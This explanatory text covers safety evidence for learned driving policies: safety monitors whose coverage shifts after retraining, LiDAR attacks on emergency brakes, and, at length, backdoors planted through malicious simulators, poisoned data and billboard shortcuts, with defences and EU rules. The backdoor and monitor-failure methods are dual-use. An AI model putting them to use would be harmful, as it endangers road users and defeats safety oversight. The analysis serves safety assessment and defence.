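Randomly careless drivers aren't trying to cause a crash, but in adversarial training, a second model controls another vehicle and searches for movements that make the policy fail. The policy is then trained on those scenes. This weakens the non-adversarial assumption, but if a car swerves into the side of the policy's car and leaves no way out, every action ends in a crash and the policy can't learn which was better. It may even become so cautious that it hardly moves.

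Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, measured how often this happens. They replaced the policy with a rule-based expert that knows the other vehicles' future movements, and counted a scene as solvable if the expert avoided a collision and completed at least 85% of its route.

Of the hostile scenes produced by the original generator, 96.05% passed the solvability test and 606 were unsolvable. Training the generator to prefer solvable scenes raised the pass rate to 99.87% and cut the number of unsolvable scenes to 20. The scenes stayed dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after this training.

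Calling these scenes "solvable" is generous, because no real driver knows exactly where the other car will go. A scene that the expert survives by moving early might be impossible for a policy that has to wait for the first sign of a swerve. The test can also miss solvable scenes, since a better driver might escape where the expert crashed.

The complete method also chooses scenes that the current policy is likely to fail. Mei and colleagues report that the method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than other methods, and that the policy crashed less and completed more of its routes in both normal and hostile traffic. They used the MetaDrive simulator, with 382 recorded nine-second scenes for training and 98 for testing.

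As with Warner and colleagues' searches, the collision rate in the hostile scenes does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic. It also does not put an upper limit on what a real attacker could achieve, because the simulated attacker can only drive a car badly and cannot interfere with the policy's sensors or plant a trigger in its training data.

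## An emergency-braking monitor behind a changing controller

Developers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can add a safety monitor, a separate system that watches the controller and brakes when it detects a hazard. If the monitor is simple enough to test thoroughly, its reliability might make up for doubts about the controller.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used the CARLA simulator to show how this reasoning can fail. After further training, their controller crashed 31% less often by itself but 13% more often with the monitor switched on. The monitor had not changed, but the controller now made fewer of the mistakes that the monitor was good at correcting.

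### The argument for a monitor

The idea is older than learned driving policies. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when the system nears an unsafe state. NVIDIA's driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a similar arrangement, running an end-to-end network alongside a conventional safety system. The network learns from real and synthetic driving data, and the design allows over-the-air updates, so the network could change after the car is sold.

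The safety argument multiplies two numbers. Monitor coverage is the share of crashes the controller would otherwise cause that the monitor prevents. Then

crash rate of the car = crash rate of the controller alone × (1 − monitor coverage)

Suppose the target is at most one crash per 100 million kilometres. Testing the whole car would take 300 million kilometres without a crash, by the rule of three. But the car also meets the target if the controller alone would crash at most once per 100,000 kilometres and the monitor prevents 99.9% of those crashes. Supporting the first figure takes 300,000 kilometres without a failure, and the second takes 3,000 simulated hazards without a miss. If the monitor's coverage never changed, developers would have to repeat only the 300,000 kilometres after each controller update.

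Careful versions of the argument reach a more limited conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) calls safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods "part of the solution", because before road testing starts there is good reason to trust them more than a learned system.

Coverage also counts only prevented crashes, so detecting a hazard is not enough. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulation in which animals crossed the road and a rule-based monitor requested braking. The system followed the planner's original path because that path had a higher score, and later braking did not prevent the collisions.

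### The hazards come from the controller

The 99.9% in the example is an average over the 3,000 hazards in the test. It applies to an updated controller only if that controller gets into the same kinds of hazard in the same proportions. This is the same-distribution assumption applied to the monitor's inputs, which depend on the controller. Retraining the controller can therefore break the assumption even if the roads, weather and traffic stay the same.

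Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes into a stationary car ahead but only 20% of crashes with vehicles coming from the side. The table compares two controllers over the same distance.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards ahead | 80 | 20 |
| Hazards from the side | 20 | 30 |
| Crashes without the monitor | 100 | 50 |
| Crashes with the monitor | 24 | 26 |
| Monitor coverage | 76% | 48% |

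Retraining halved the number of crashes the controller would cause alone, but the car now crashes slightly more often. Anyone who assumed that coverage was still 76% would have expected 12 crashes instead of 26.

Lower coverage does not always make the car more dangerous. If retraining had left the hazards from the side at 20, coverage would have fallen to 55%, but the car would have crashed only 18 times. The harm came from the ten new hazards that the monitor handles badly. More generally, according to Popov and Strigini (2010) in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, improving one component is sure to help the whole system only if that component still handles correctly every situation that it did before. Retraining a neural network does not guarantee this, because it can change the network's behaviour everywhere.

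Popov and Strigini's mathematical model applies to any program with a separate checker. In the model, the checker's coverage is defined only for a specified program, or range of possible programs, that it has to watch. Changing the program can in principle change the coverage to any value between 0 and 1.

Under this model, a crash estimate can also be wrong without any retraining. A tester might measure coverage separately for each kind of road and average the results by how common each kind is. Suppose half of all trips are on easy roads and half are on hard ones. On easy roads, the controller fails once in 1,000 trips and the monitor prevents 90% of the crashes. On hard roads, the controller fails nine times in 1,000 trips and the monitor prevents 50%. The average failure rate is 5 in 1,000 and the average coverage is 70%, which suggests 1.5 crashes per 1,000 trips. The true figure is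 2.3, because most failures happen where the monitor is weak. If the monitor were strongest where the controller was weakest, the same method would overestimate the crash rate.

### Five checkpoints and 2,400 scenarios

To find out whether this happens in practice, Terrosi and colleagues trained a driving network by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages, called checkpoints. Their monitor, which used no machine learning, detected objects with a simulated LiDAR, a sensor the controller did not use. It estimated the objects' relative speed from two consecutive scans and braked when an object was so close that the car could not stop safely if it braked any later.

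The team created 2,400 scenarios by combining 150 starting points, each with its own route, with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. The other levels doubled the vehicles, the pedestrians or both. Every checkpoint drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination.

The team then replayed each recorded drive with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. With this limit, the replay showed whether the monitor could prevent that particular crash. Without it, a false alarm early in the drive could have slowed the car enough for it to miss the hazard.

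The figures below are averages over the four traffic levels.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Monitor coverage | 73% | 75% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.256 | 0.154 | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.174 |

The fifth checkpoint had the fewest crashes by itself, but the second had the fewest with the monitor. Suppose a developer had measured coverage with the second checkpoint and then released the fifth, assuming that coverage at each traffic level was unchanged. The developer would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the measured rate of 0.174. The reversal was largest with twice as many vehicles and the original number of pedestrians, where the fifth checkpoint had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor but 18% more with it.

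An earlier check would not have revealed the problem. Coverage hardly changed between the first and second checkpoints, and a prediction based on the first would have been almost right (0.161 predicted, 0.154 measured). Stable coverage after one update is therefore weak evidence that coverage will hold after the next.

The drop in coverage is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in the car's crash rate is less certain. If all 2,400 drives ended in a crash, the most the design allows, the monitor missed about 610 crashes with the second checkpoint and 1,010 with the fifth. With those numbers, if the drives were independent, two equally safe cars would differ by 13% or more in about one in 60 comparisons. The 18% difference at a single traffic level would occur in about one in nine comparisons. All five checkpoints also come from the same training process, so the experiment cannot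 show how often further training makes a car less safe.

### A very immature car and a harmless monitor

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate for real cars. On its own, even the fifth checkpoint crashed about every 2.4 kilometres, which gave the team plenty of crashes to count. But a mature controller fails in different situations, so the monitor's coverage could change more or less than it did here.

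The monitor also could not cause a crash, because the replay ignored its false alarms. In real traffic, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A fuller formula is

crash rate of the car = crash rate of the controller alone × (1 − monitor coverage) + rate of crashes the monitor causes

The added term could matter a lot for this monitor, which raised unnecessary alerts in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that averages one unnecessary alert every 10 to 25 seconds, although the alerts probably came in clusters. The added term also depends on the controller. Terrosi and colleagues give the example of a controller that learns bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake.

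They conclude that developers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. For a good controller, this removes the reduction in test driving that made the argument attractive. A controller that gets into a hazard once per 100,000 kilometres must drive 300 million kilometres to produce 3,000 hazards of its own, as far as testing the whole car directly would require. Searching for rare failures in simulation can shorten this, but the result depends on the assumed traffic.

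Statistical methods can carry over some evidence from an earlier version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends a cautious form of Bayesian inference to vehicles whose software or surroundings have changed. The assessor has to state what is known about how the old and new failure rates relate, such as the probability that the new version is no worse. The CARLA experiment shows why better driving by the controller alone is not enough to support such a statement.

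Another approach is to update the monitor too. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes an alarm that depends on both the policy and a barrier, a learned function meant to separate safe states from unsafe ones. The update method can therefore retrain the policy, the barrier, or both from recorded runs. No run set off the alarm after the update, but these runs began from the same starting states as before. A monitor that changes with the controller also loses the main advantage of a simple, fixed one, that engineers need to verify it only once.

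### When someone interferes with the monitor's sensor

Giving the monitor its own sensor helps against accidental faults, because two different sensors are less likely to miss the same object. But an attacker can target the monitor's sensor. Researchers have shown that objects placed near a road can make LiDAR software miss obstacles, report false ones or misjudge distances. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) studies how such errors affect the systems that are supposed to prevent a crash.

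The team tested an automatic emergency brake and an adaptive cruise control, both with simple fixed rules, in a driving simulator. They used six kinds of scenario, including highway following, stop-and-go traffic and vehicles cutting in, and ran each kind 120 times without interference, for 720 runs in total. They then repeated the scenarios with errors in the list of detected objects, and again with extra safeguards in the controllers.

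Without interference, there were no collisions in highway following or in three of the other kinds of scenario. The errors had these effects on the highway:

- When the vehicle ahead briefly disappeared from the list, the car collided in 27.3% of runs. The brake treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, and so started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.
- When a false obstacle appeared, the car braked hard in 41.8% of runs. It hit nothing, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the gap in traffic shrank to less than 1.2 seconds, which raised the risk of a rear-end collision.
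- When the distance to the vehicle ahead appeared 20% too long, braking started half a second late on average.

In all of these runs, the controllers followed their rules, but their design relies on perception errors being short and unrelated. If a sensor misses an object in 1% of scans, independently each time, it misses the object five times in a row only once in ten billion attempts. An attacker can cause all five misses together. So can a reflective wall, as in the corridor where the model racing cars crashed, but an attacker can also time the misses to do the most damage.

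The safeguards made the brake wait until an obstacle had appeared in several consecutive frames, limited sudden changes in braking, and slowed the car when detections became unstable. Slowing down cut collisions after a disappearing vehicle from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and lengthened trips by 6.8%. With all the safeguards on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%. Waiting for confirmation also delays braking for real obstacles. At 108 kilometres per hour and ten scans per second, two extra scans leave six metres less for braking.

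Ganiuly and colleagues conclude that better perception alone cannot make a car safe, and that safety controllers must be designed with hostile input in mind. The qualitative result is convincing because the failures follow directly from the controllers' rules. The percentages are less useful because the team inserted errors after the perception stage instead of attacking a sensor. The 27.3% collision rate therefore assumes that an attack has already worked, and the chance of that was not measured. In the baseline runs, the emergency brake was set to act when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, and it acted in 6.1% of runs, even though the shortest time to collision in any run was 1.6 seconds. The car may have perceived obstacles as closer than they were, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

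Coverage measured in ordinary driving therefore cannot support a safety claim about driving under attack. An attacker who hides real obstacles lowers coverage, and one who creates false obstacles raises the rate of crashes the monitor causes.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data. It seems a natural remedy when the same-distribution assumption fails. The Oxford study's stopping rule for uncertain steering networks had a similar purpose.

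One common design is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training set, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator and includes out-of-distribution detection. The paper also presents a complete safety case for the brake's learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and regulators increasingly ask for one.

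*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews what such detectors can add to a safety case. Before release, they can reveal gaps in the training data and conditions in which the model is unreliable, so developers can collect more data or narrow the conditions for which they claim safety. On the road, an alarm can trigger a handover to a person or a simpler fallback system. A lasting rise in alarms can show that the conditions assumed in the safety case no longer hold and that developers need to revise it.

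However, a detector's accuracy does not measure safety. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. At ten images per second, it raises a false alarm about every ten seconds, and only about 1% of its alarms are correct. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore the detector, while missed cases let a hazardous drive continue.

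Unfamiliar inputs are also often harmless. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings, for which a black ceiling would be new but irrelevant to the task. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) reports reinforcement learning experiments in which it was difficult to separate harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. It also reports that standard evaluations can be misleading, depending on how the tester defines "unknown". Inputs that look ordinary but mean something different are another weak point. Hodge and colleagues call the gap in performance between these and obviously strange inputs an open problem. They add that few studies report how long detection takes, and fewer still give the worst-case time, which matters for an emergency brake.

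Borg and colleagues found that training in a simulator particularly limits the value of negative examples, which for their brake are scenes without a pedestrian. A simulator contains only the objects someone has modelled, while a real street has many other things that a network could mistake for a person. A detector that learned what is normal from the same simulator might flag nearly every real image, or its developers might have to set its threshold so high that it misses real dangers.

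Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have prevented the failure in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment. All five checkpoints drove the same 2,400 scenarios, with the same streets and amounts of traffic, but they created different mixes of hazards. A car that turns into another's path on a familiar street can produce entirely familiar images until just before the crash. Similarly, an attack may go unnoticed because a false obstacle with a plausible shape can look like an ordinary car.

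A detector could instead compare the hazards that reach the monitor with those in the original coverage test. In the example with 76% coverage, one hazard in five came from the side before retraining, and three in five did afterwards. Six side hazards among the first ten after retraining would make a developer suspicious. But if those ten occurred on the road, about five would already have ended in a crash, so developers should make the comparison in simulation, before the update reaches any cars.

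## Poisoned simulators and training data

A developer who checks a driving policy in simulation has to trust whoever built the simulator. In February 2026, researchers at Northeastern University showed that they could alter a simulator to plant hidden behaviour in the policies trained in it. The policies did their ordinary task almost as well as before, but in about 92% of simulated cases where a particular object came into view, one of these policies took an action the researchers had chosen. The planted behaviour also carried over to small physical robots, though the researchers did not test it on a road car.

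### What a backdoor does

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 survey of attacks on vehicle cameras and other sensors, describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor by embedding its trigger in the training data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists backdoors that act on perception, planning or action, so a backdoor can make a vehicle miss an obstacle or steer wrongly.

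Unlike sensor spoofing or the hostile traffic in adversarial training, a backdoor is a weakness that somebody put into the policy on purpose.

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the policy takes the planted action when the trigger appears and drives well otherwise. A policy that drove badly everywhere would never be deployed.

### An attacker who supplies the simulator

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who develops an accurate simulator, alters it and releases it. Robotics teams download it, define their own tasks and rewards, and train their policies in it. The attacker doesn't need to know the task or the training algorithm.

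Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning needed access to the rewards. Training reinforces rewarded actions, so the obvious way to plant an action is to reward it when the trigger is present. Some attacks also read the rewards to find out which actions had worked well. To read or change rewards, an attacker needs deep access, such as control of the training process or malware on the training computer. Many robotics simulators don't handle rewards; they receive an action and return the new state, and the user's program computes the reward.

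The new attack changes the consequences of actions in the simulator but not the reward function. When the trigger appears in training, the planted action has its normal outcome, while any other action tends to lead to a worse one. The user's reward function then scores these outcomes correctly.

Suppose a policy's expected score for a drive is 100 points. When the trigger appears, the expected score stays at 100 if the policy takes the planted action, but falls to 90 if it does anything else. An algorithm that maximises points will learn to choose the planted action. This scoring creates no incentive to change how the policy drives the rest of the time.

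Rathbun and colleagues prove both parts of this argument. In the altered simulator, every optimal policy takes the planted action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal at the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never the best way to do the task, which is true of almost any driving task.

Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed in practice. But it suggests that better training makes the attack more reliable. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, a policy trained with one algorithm scored about 1,600 and took the planted action in 92.4% of triggered cases. A policy trained with another algorithm scored about 14,700 and took it in 99.5%.

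### Two robots at an intersection

The task closest to driving used two small wheeled robots, called Turtlebots, whose paths crossed. One followed a fixed program. The learned policy drove the other, setting each wheel's speed from depth-camera images, and had to let the first robot pass before crossing. The planted action was to accelerate straight ahead.

The table gives simulated results, averaged over five training runs. The two earlier attacks had access to rewards, and the team adapted both to continuous wheel speeds.

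| How the policy was trained | Planted action taken when triggered | Score on the normal task |
|---|---|---|
| Clean simulator | does not apply | 238.4 |
| Malicious simulator | 92.3% | 226.7 |
| TrojDRL, an earlier attack | 65.5% | 223.8 |
| SleeperNets, an earlier attack | 99.8% | 158.6 |

SleeperNets planted the action most reliably, but it cut the normal score by a third, which a developer would probably notice. The malicious simulator cut it by 5%. If the published spread is the variation between training runs, two equally good methods would differ by that much about one time in seven. A real victim also would not have the 238.4 score for comparison, because measuring it requires a clean copy of the simulator.

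The 92.3% is the share of triggered situations in which the policy's command came close to the planted one. It is not a crash rate, because whether a collision follows depends on where the other robot is.

The team then moved the policies to real robots in an arena that closely matched the simulated one, with plain walls to hide the background. Without the trigger, the Turtlebot waited and crossed safely. With the trigger in view, it drove into the other robot, in one case after it had begun to stop. A larger robot, which had learned to carry a ball on a plate to a table, turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

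Rathbun and colleagues believe these are the first backdoors from reinforcement learning to cause harmful behaviour in real robots. Their evidence is videos and recordings of the robots' speeds, which show that the transfer can happen but not how often. The arena was also far simpler than a street, where lighting, weather and clutter could hide a trigger or change its appearance.

### Why more test runs can miss it

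Suppose the trigger appears by chance in a fraction q of test runs, independently each time. The probability that all n runs miss it is

(1 − q)^n

The first worked example had 300,000 simulated trips without a failure. With that many runs:

- If q is 1 in 100,000, the chance of missing the trigger is 0.99999^300,000, or about 5%.
- If q is 1 in 10 million, the chance is about 97%.
- If q is 0, the chance is 1, and it stays 1 for any number of runs.

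q can realistically be exactly zero. A simulator without a model of the trigger object can never show it, and an attacker who supplies the test simulator can keep the trigger out of the tests. Even if the trigger appears once, a developer might dismiss a single strange failure in 300,000 runs as a software glitch.

Unlike poisoning, random noise causes failures at a rate that simulation can estimate. Suppose a sensor fault that the simulator reproduces makes the policy fail on one run in 1,000. Then 300,000 runs would produce about 300 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 11% at 95% confidence. Four times as many runs would halve that margin. The estimate also applies on the road if the fault is equally common there.

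A trigger has no such fixed rate, because the attacker decides how often it appears in use. If the attacker shows it on one trip in 1,000, and nine in ten of those trips end in a crash, the real failure probability is at least 0.0009, or 90 times the bound of 1 in 100,000 that the clean runs seemed to support. If the attacker shows it to one targeted car on a chosen trip, the failure probability for that trip is 90%. The simulated runs were a fair sample of ordinary driving, so the error lies entirely in d(R₀, R), the distance that the non-adversarial assumption sets to zero.

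A backdoor can also sit in a part of a network that tests rarely use. El Periódico's *Un “punto ciego” de la IA podría permitir a ciberdelincuentes secuestrar vehículos* (2026) reports on VillainNet, an attack devised by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology. It targets networks that contain a huge number of smaller networks and switch between them to suit the task. The attack poisons one of the smaller networks and stays inactive until the car uses that one. It then succeeds about 99% of the time, and finding it could make a safety audit up to 66 times as expensive.

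### Other cars as the trigger

A trigger can also be a pattern of traffic. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) studied a controller for a single automated car among human drivers on a circular track. Human drivers on such a track tend to brake in waves, which a car trained by reinforcement learning can smooth out. The team retrained the controller on a mix of genuine and poisoned data. Certain combinations of speed and spacing then made the car either bring back the traffic jam or accelerate into the vehicle ahead.

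The car crashed in all 20 simulated traffic situations the team tried with the trigger present, although the controller lost at most 1% of its reward without it. At 95% confidence, the attack's success rate is therefore at least 86%, but only in that simulator and in traffic moving at about 14 kilometres per hour.

The team's triggers were close enough to genuine traffic data, by a standard statistical measure, to pass a check for outliers. But a trigger that resembles ordinary traffic is more likely to occur by chance. Its q is then above zero, so long tests might reveal it.

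During use, however, an attacker can cause the trigger to occur. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, calculated the situations from which the driver ahead can create the trigger by speeding up or slowing down. In simulated traffic that started from those situations, the attacker succeeded almost every time. A trigger that rarely occurs in testing can therefore be almost certain to occur when an attacker is driving in front.

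Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, applied backdoor attacks to policies that learn from a fixed set of recorded drives. Their attacker works for an outside company that labels the data and can alter the recorded actions and rewards. The trigger is a coordinated manoeuvre by two other cars. The team tested three such manoeuvres in the MetaDrive simulator, using a sudden left turn as the planted action and running 100 drives for each result.

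| Drives that failed to reach the destination | Easy maps | Hard maps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean policy | 0% | 18% |
| Poisoned policies, no trigger | 0% | 21% to 33% |
| Poisoned policies, with trigger | 90% to 100% | 56% to 100% |

On easy maps, nothing in ordinary driving revealed the backdoor. On hard maps, the poisoned policies did somewhat worse than the clean one even without the trigger, so a developer with a clean policy for comparison might have become suspicious.

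Behaviour cloning was less susceptible than the other training methods. On hard maps, a cloned policy failed on 35% of drives without the trigger and 31% with it. But the cloned policies drove poorly even without the trigger, and on easy maps the trigger raised their failure rate from 33% to 90%.

Testers have many more chances to come across the behaviour by accident if the policy also responds to manoeuvres that resemble its trigger. Similar but harmless manoeuvres caused failures on 78% to 100% of drives without a step that the team added to make the trigger more specific, and on 13% or less with it.

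A trigger that depends on exact timing may be harder to activate on a real road. MetaDrive gives the policy processed information about its surroundings, whereas a real car has to estimate the movements of other vehicles from noisy sensors. The experiments do not show whether such a trigger would still work when those estimates are inaccurate.

### Correct labels, wrong lesson

An attacker may not need access to the training files. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) manipulated the roadside in the CARLA simulator while a car was collecting data. A network that recognised traffic lights in one town was only 65.51% accurate in a second town, so they retrained it for the second town. During data collection, the pictures on billboards beside some of the lights changed in step with the signals. The network learned to rely partly on the billboards, and the attacker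 later changed which picture went with which colour.

Retraining on clean data raised accuracy in the second town to 98.25%. After the attack, accuracy was 77% when the team manipulated three of the 37 lights and 33.89% when it manipulated all of them. The second figure is about what guessing among three colours would achieve. The experiment tested only image recognition, so it doesn't show how often a car would run a red light.

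These training data satisfy the noise-free assumption because every image is an accurate record of the scene and every label is correct. An audit of the labels would find no errors. Testing on held-out images from the same period would also miss the problem, because the billboards match the lights in those images too. The mechanism is the same as in Comma AI's first simulator, where the policy learned to steer by flaws in the images, but here somebody added the shortcut deliberately.

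*BadDreamer* (2026) describes an attack on a driving world model in which the attacker adds a small share of altered videos to the fine-tuning data but leaves the recorded actions unchanged. When the attacker's trigger appears, the model predicts a clear road, and the path planner takes no evasive action. Developers who check prediction quality and ordinary driving performance are unlikely to test the rare situations that contain the trigger.

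### Defending the training supply chain

The simplest precaution is to use a simulator whose code the developer can read. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend open-source or in-house simulators, but they warn that inspection can miss their attack because its traces can look much like ordinary domain randomization. Reading code is even less useful for a learned simulator, because its behaviour depends on its trained parameters.

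The training data are a better place to look for a trigger than the test results. A policy can learn to respond to a trigger only if something in its training represents that trigger, so q cannot be zero there. If the trigger appears in one training frame in 1,000, the chance that 5,000 randomly chosen frames all miss it is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. The reviewer still has to recognise the trigger among thousands of deliberately disturbed images, but the low chance of missing it is a good reason to keep a random sample of what the policy observed during training, even when the simulator generates that data as training runs.

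Training a new policy from scratch in a second, independently sourced simulator helps if that simulator is clean. Testing the old policy there is a much weaker safeguard. Such a test can expose a policy that relies on image flaws, as in Comma AI's tests, but a policy with a backdoor would pass because it drives well when its trigger is missing.

Further training on clean data has also proved insufficient against attacks of this type, according to *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), a survey that now covers 86 studies.

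Data provenance means keeping a record of who collected, labelled and changed each item. A developer that keeps the original recordings could compare them with the labelled data and discover that a labelling company had altered actions or rewards. Digital signatures can also reveal changes made between the car and the data centre. Neither check would have stopped the billboard attack, because the developer's own car took genuine pictures and an honest person labelled them.

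Other methods look for the trigger itself or for its effects:

- *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a search for sequences of an opponent's actions that make a policy perform badly. It doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, and it doesn't have to wait for the trigger to turn up by chance. However, it can find only triggers that the search environment is able to produce.
- *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes a detector that works while the policy is running. Its published tests used Atari games and multi-agent benchmarks, not driving.
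- Chen and colleagues smoothed the recorded trajectories before training. When the planted action was sudden braking, this cut failures with the trigger from 100% to between 21% and 31%. When it was a sudden left turn, all drives still failed. A second defence, which limits the influence of unusual training examples, prevented no failures in either case.

Several older detectors need clean data as a reference for normal behaviour. A developer whose simulator is compromised may have none, and Rathbun and colleagues add that attackers can evade two of the best-known general methods anyway. Across all kinds of attack, Demontis and colleagues found only two defences that had been evaluated on driving tasks and none that had been tested on a real vehicle.

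An independent emergency brake could still prevent some damage, for instance when the planted action is to accelerate towards an obstacle. But an attacker who knows the brake's weaknesses can choose an action it handles badly, such as a sudden turn off the road.

### No known case on the road

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of a planted backdoor causing a production vehicle to misbehave. Recent news coverage is about research. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes planted trigger words in robots and a system that screens a robot's plans before it acts. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) covers signs that mislead a driving model during use, which requires no poisoning, and says they are not necessarily a danger to existing automated vehicles yet. Demontis and colleagues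 also note that researchers have tried most attacks only in simulators.

Such an attack would probably be difficult, and anyone with enough access or patience to carry it out could probably harm a car in a simpler way. The attacker has to get a poisoned simulator or dataset into a company's training process. The backdoor then has to survive later rounds of training and still work despite the errors of real sensors, and someone has to present the trigger at the right moment.

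The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary fault, because a backdoor can stay inactive until someone uses it, while ordinary faults show up at random as a fleet covers more miles. Even after a backdoor is used, investigators might mistake the crash for a normal error by a learned policy. Nobody knows how many attempts there have been, so there is no basis for estimating the probability of an attack.

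A developer can still claim from the 300,000 clean runs that the controller fails in fewer than one in 100,000 simulated trips if nobody has planted a trigger. Evidence that nobody has planted one has to come from control over the code and data, because more runs of the same kind cannot provide it.

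## What vehicle rules ask of simulation evidence

Regulators accept simulated tests as evidence only if the developer first shows that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. The European Union has had detailed requirements for this since 2022, and a United Nations regulation with similar aims could enter into force in early 2027. These rules focus on the simulator used for testing and much less on the one used to train the policy. The safety rules and the cybersecurity rules can therefore both fail to cover a poisoned training simulator, like that of Rathbun and colleagues.

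### The EU's credibility assessment

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of the driving system in fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), was a step toward allowing unlimited sales of self-parking cars, which had been capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The amendment did not change the requirements for simulation.

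Simulation can't be the only evidence. The approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including five minutes of lane keeping, a pedestrian crossing the road at 5 km/h and vehicles cutting in at various distances. These tests can expose gross errors but not rare ones. The manufacturer must use other evidence to show that the car stays under control in conditions that nobody tests physically, and simulation is the obvious choice.

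The manufacturer describes its simulator in a "simulation handbook", which has to cover:

1. **Scope:** what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where it stops being valid.
2. **Data:** which real measurements the manufacturer used to check and calibrate it, and how their coverage, signal-to-noise ratio and sensor bias affect the model.
3. **Verification:** tests for coding and numerical errors, and an analysis of which parameters affect the results most.
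4. **Validation:** a comparison with reality on measures such as detection rate, speed or time to collision.
5. **Uncertainty:** an estimate of how far errors in the inputs, parameters and structure could change the results, with safety margins to match.

Like the term Vincent and colleagues add to their bound, the safety margin accounts for the gap between simulator and reality, and the developer has to supply both values. The regulation also leaves the required accuracy to the manufacturer, who chooses the measures and the threshold and justifies them to the authority.

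This freedom is reasonable because a parking simulator can tolerate errors in tyre physics that would ruin a simulated J-turn. But the choice of measure can decide whether a simulator passes. Chandra Shekar and colleagues' simulator would pass on heading change but fail on sideways acceleration.

The manufacturer may also validate the parts of a simulator separately. Suppose it checks the camera model on a stationary car and the vehicle model without a camera. Hard braking tips a real car's nose down, which shifts the horizon in the image and could make the policy misjudge distances. Neither check would reveal an error in how the simulator combines the two models.

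The rules require the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. No comparison with reality can fully establish this. If a simulator matches reality at 30 and 50 km/h, it is probably accurate at 40 too, because the physics changes smoothly in between, but those comparisons are little help in judging its accuracy on ice.

### Covering a condition and getting its frequency right

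The EU text addresses the same-distribution assumption by requiring simulated data to sufficiently reflect the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. But this domain doesn't specify how often each condition occurs, as a distribution would.

Suppose a car fails on one trip in 100 in rain and one in 100,000 in dry weather. If 1% of the simulated trips are in rain, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 9,100. If 20% are, it is about 1 in 500. Both sets of trips include rain, so an auditor who checked only which conditions were covered would accept either.

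Hodge and colleagues describe another gap, which arises when a traffic sign is inside the operational design domain but so rare in the training images that the network never learns it. The policy then can't handle the sign, even though the car is within its approved conditions.

The rules address the noise-free assumption more directly. The manufacturer must document sensor noise in the simulator's data and show that perception is robust to sensor malfunctions and bad weather.

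The simulator requirements all concern tools for validating the driving system, so a manufacturer that trains in one simulator and tests in another has to put only the second through the credibility assessment. This is defensible for ordinary training errors, because a badly trained policy should fail a good test. But testing won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears in the tests.

### The UN regulation and the safety case

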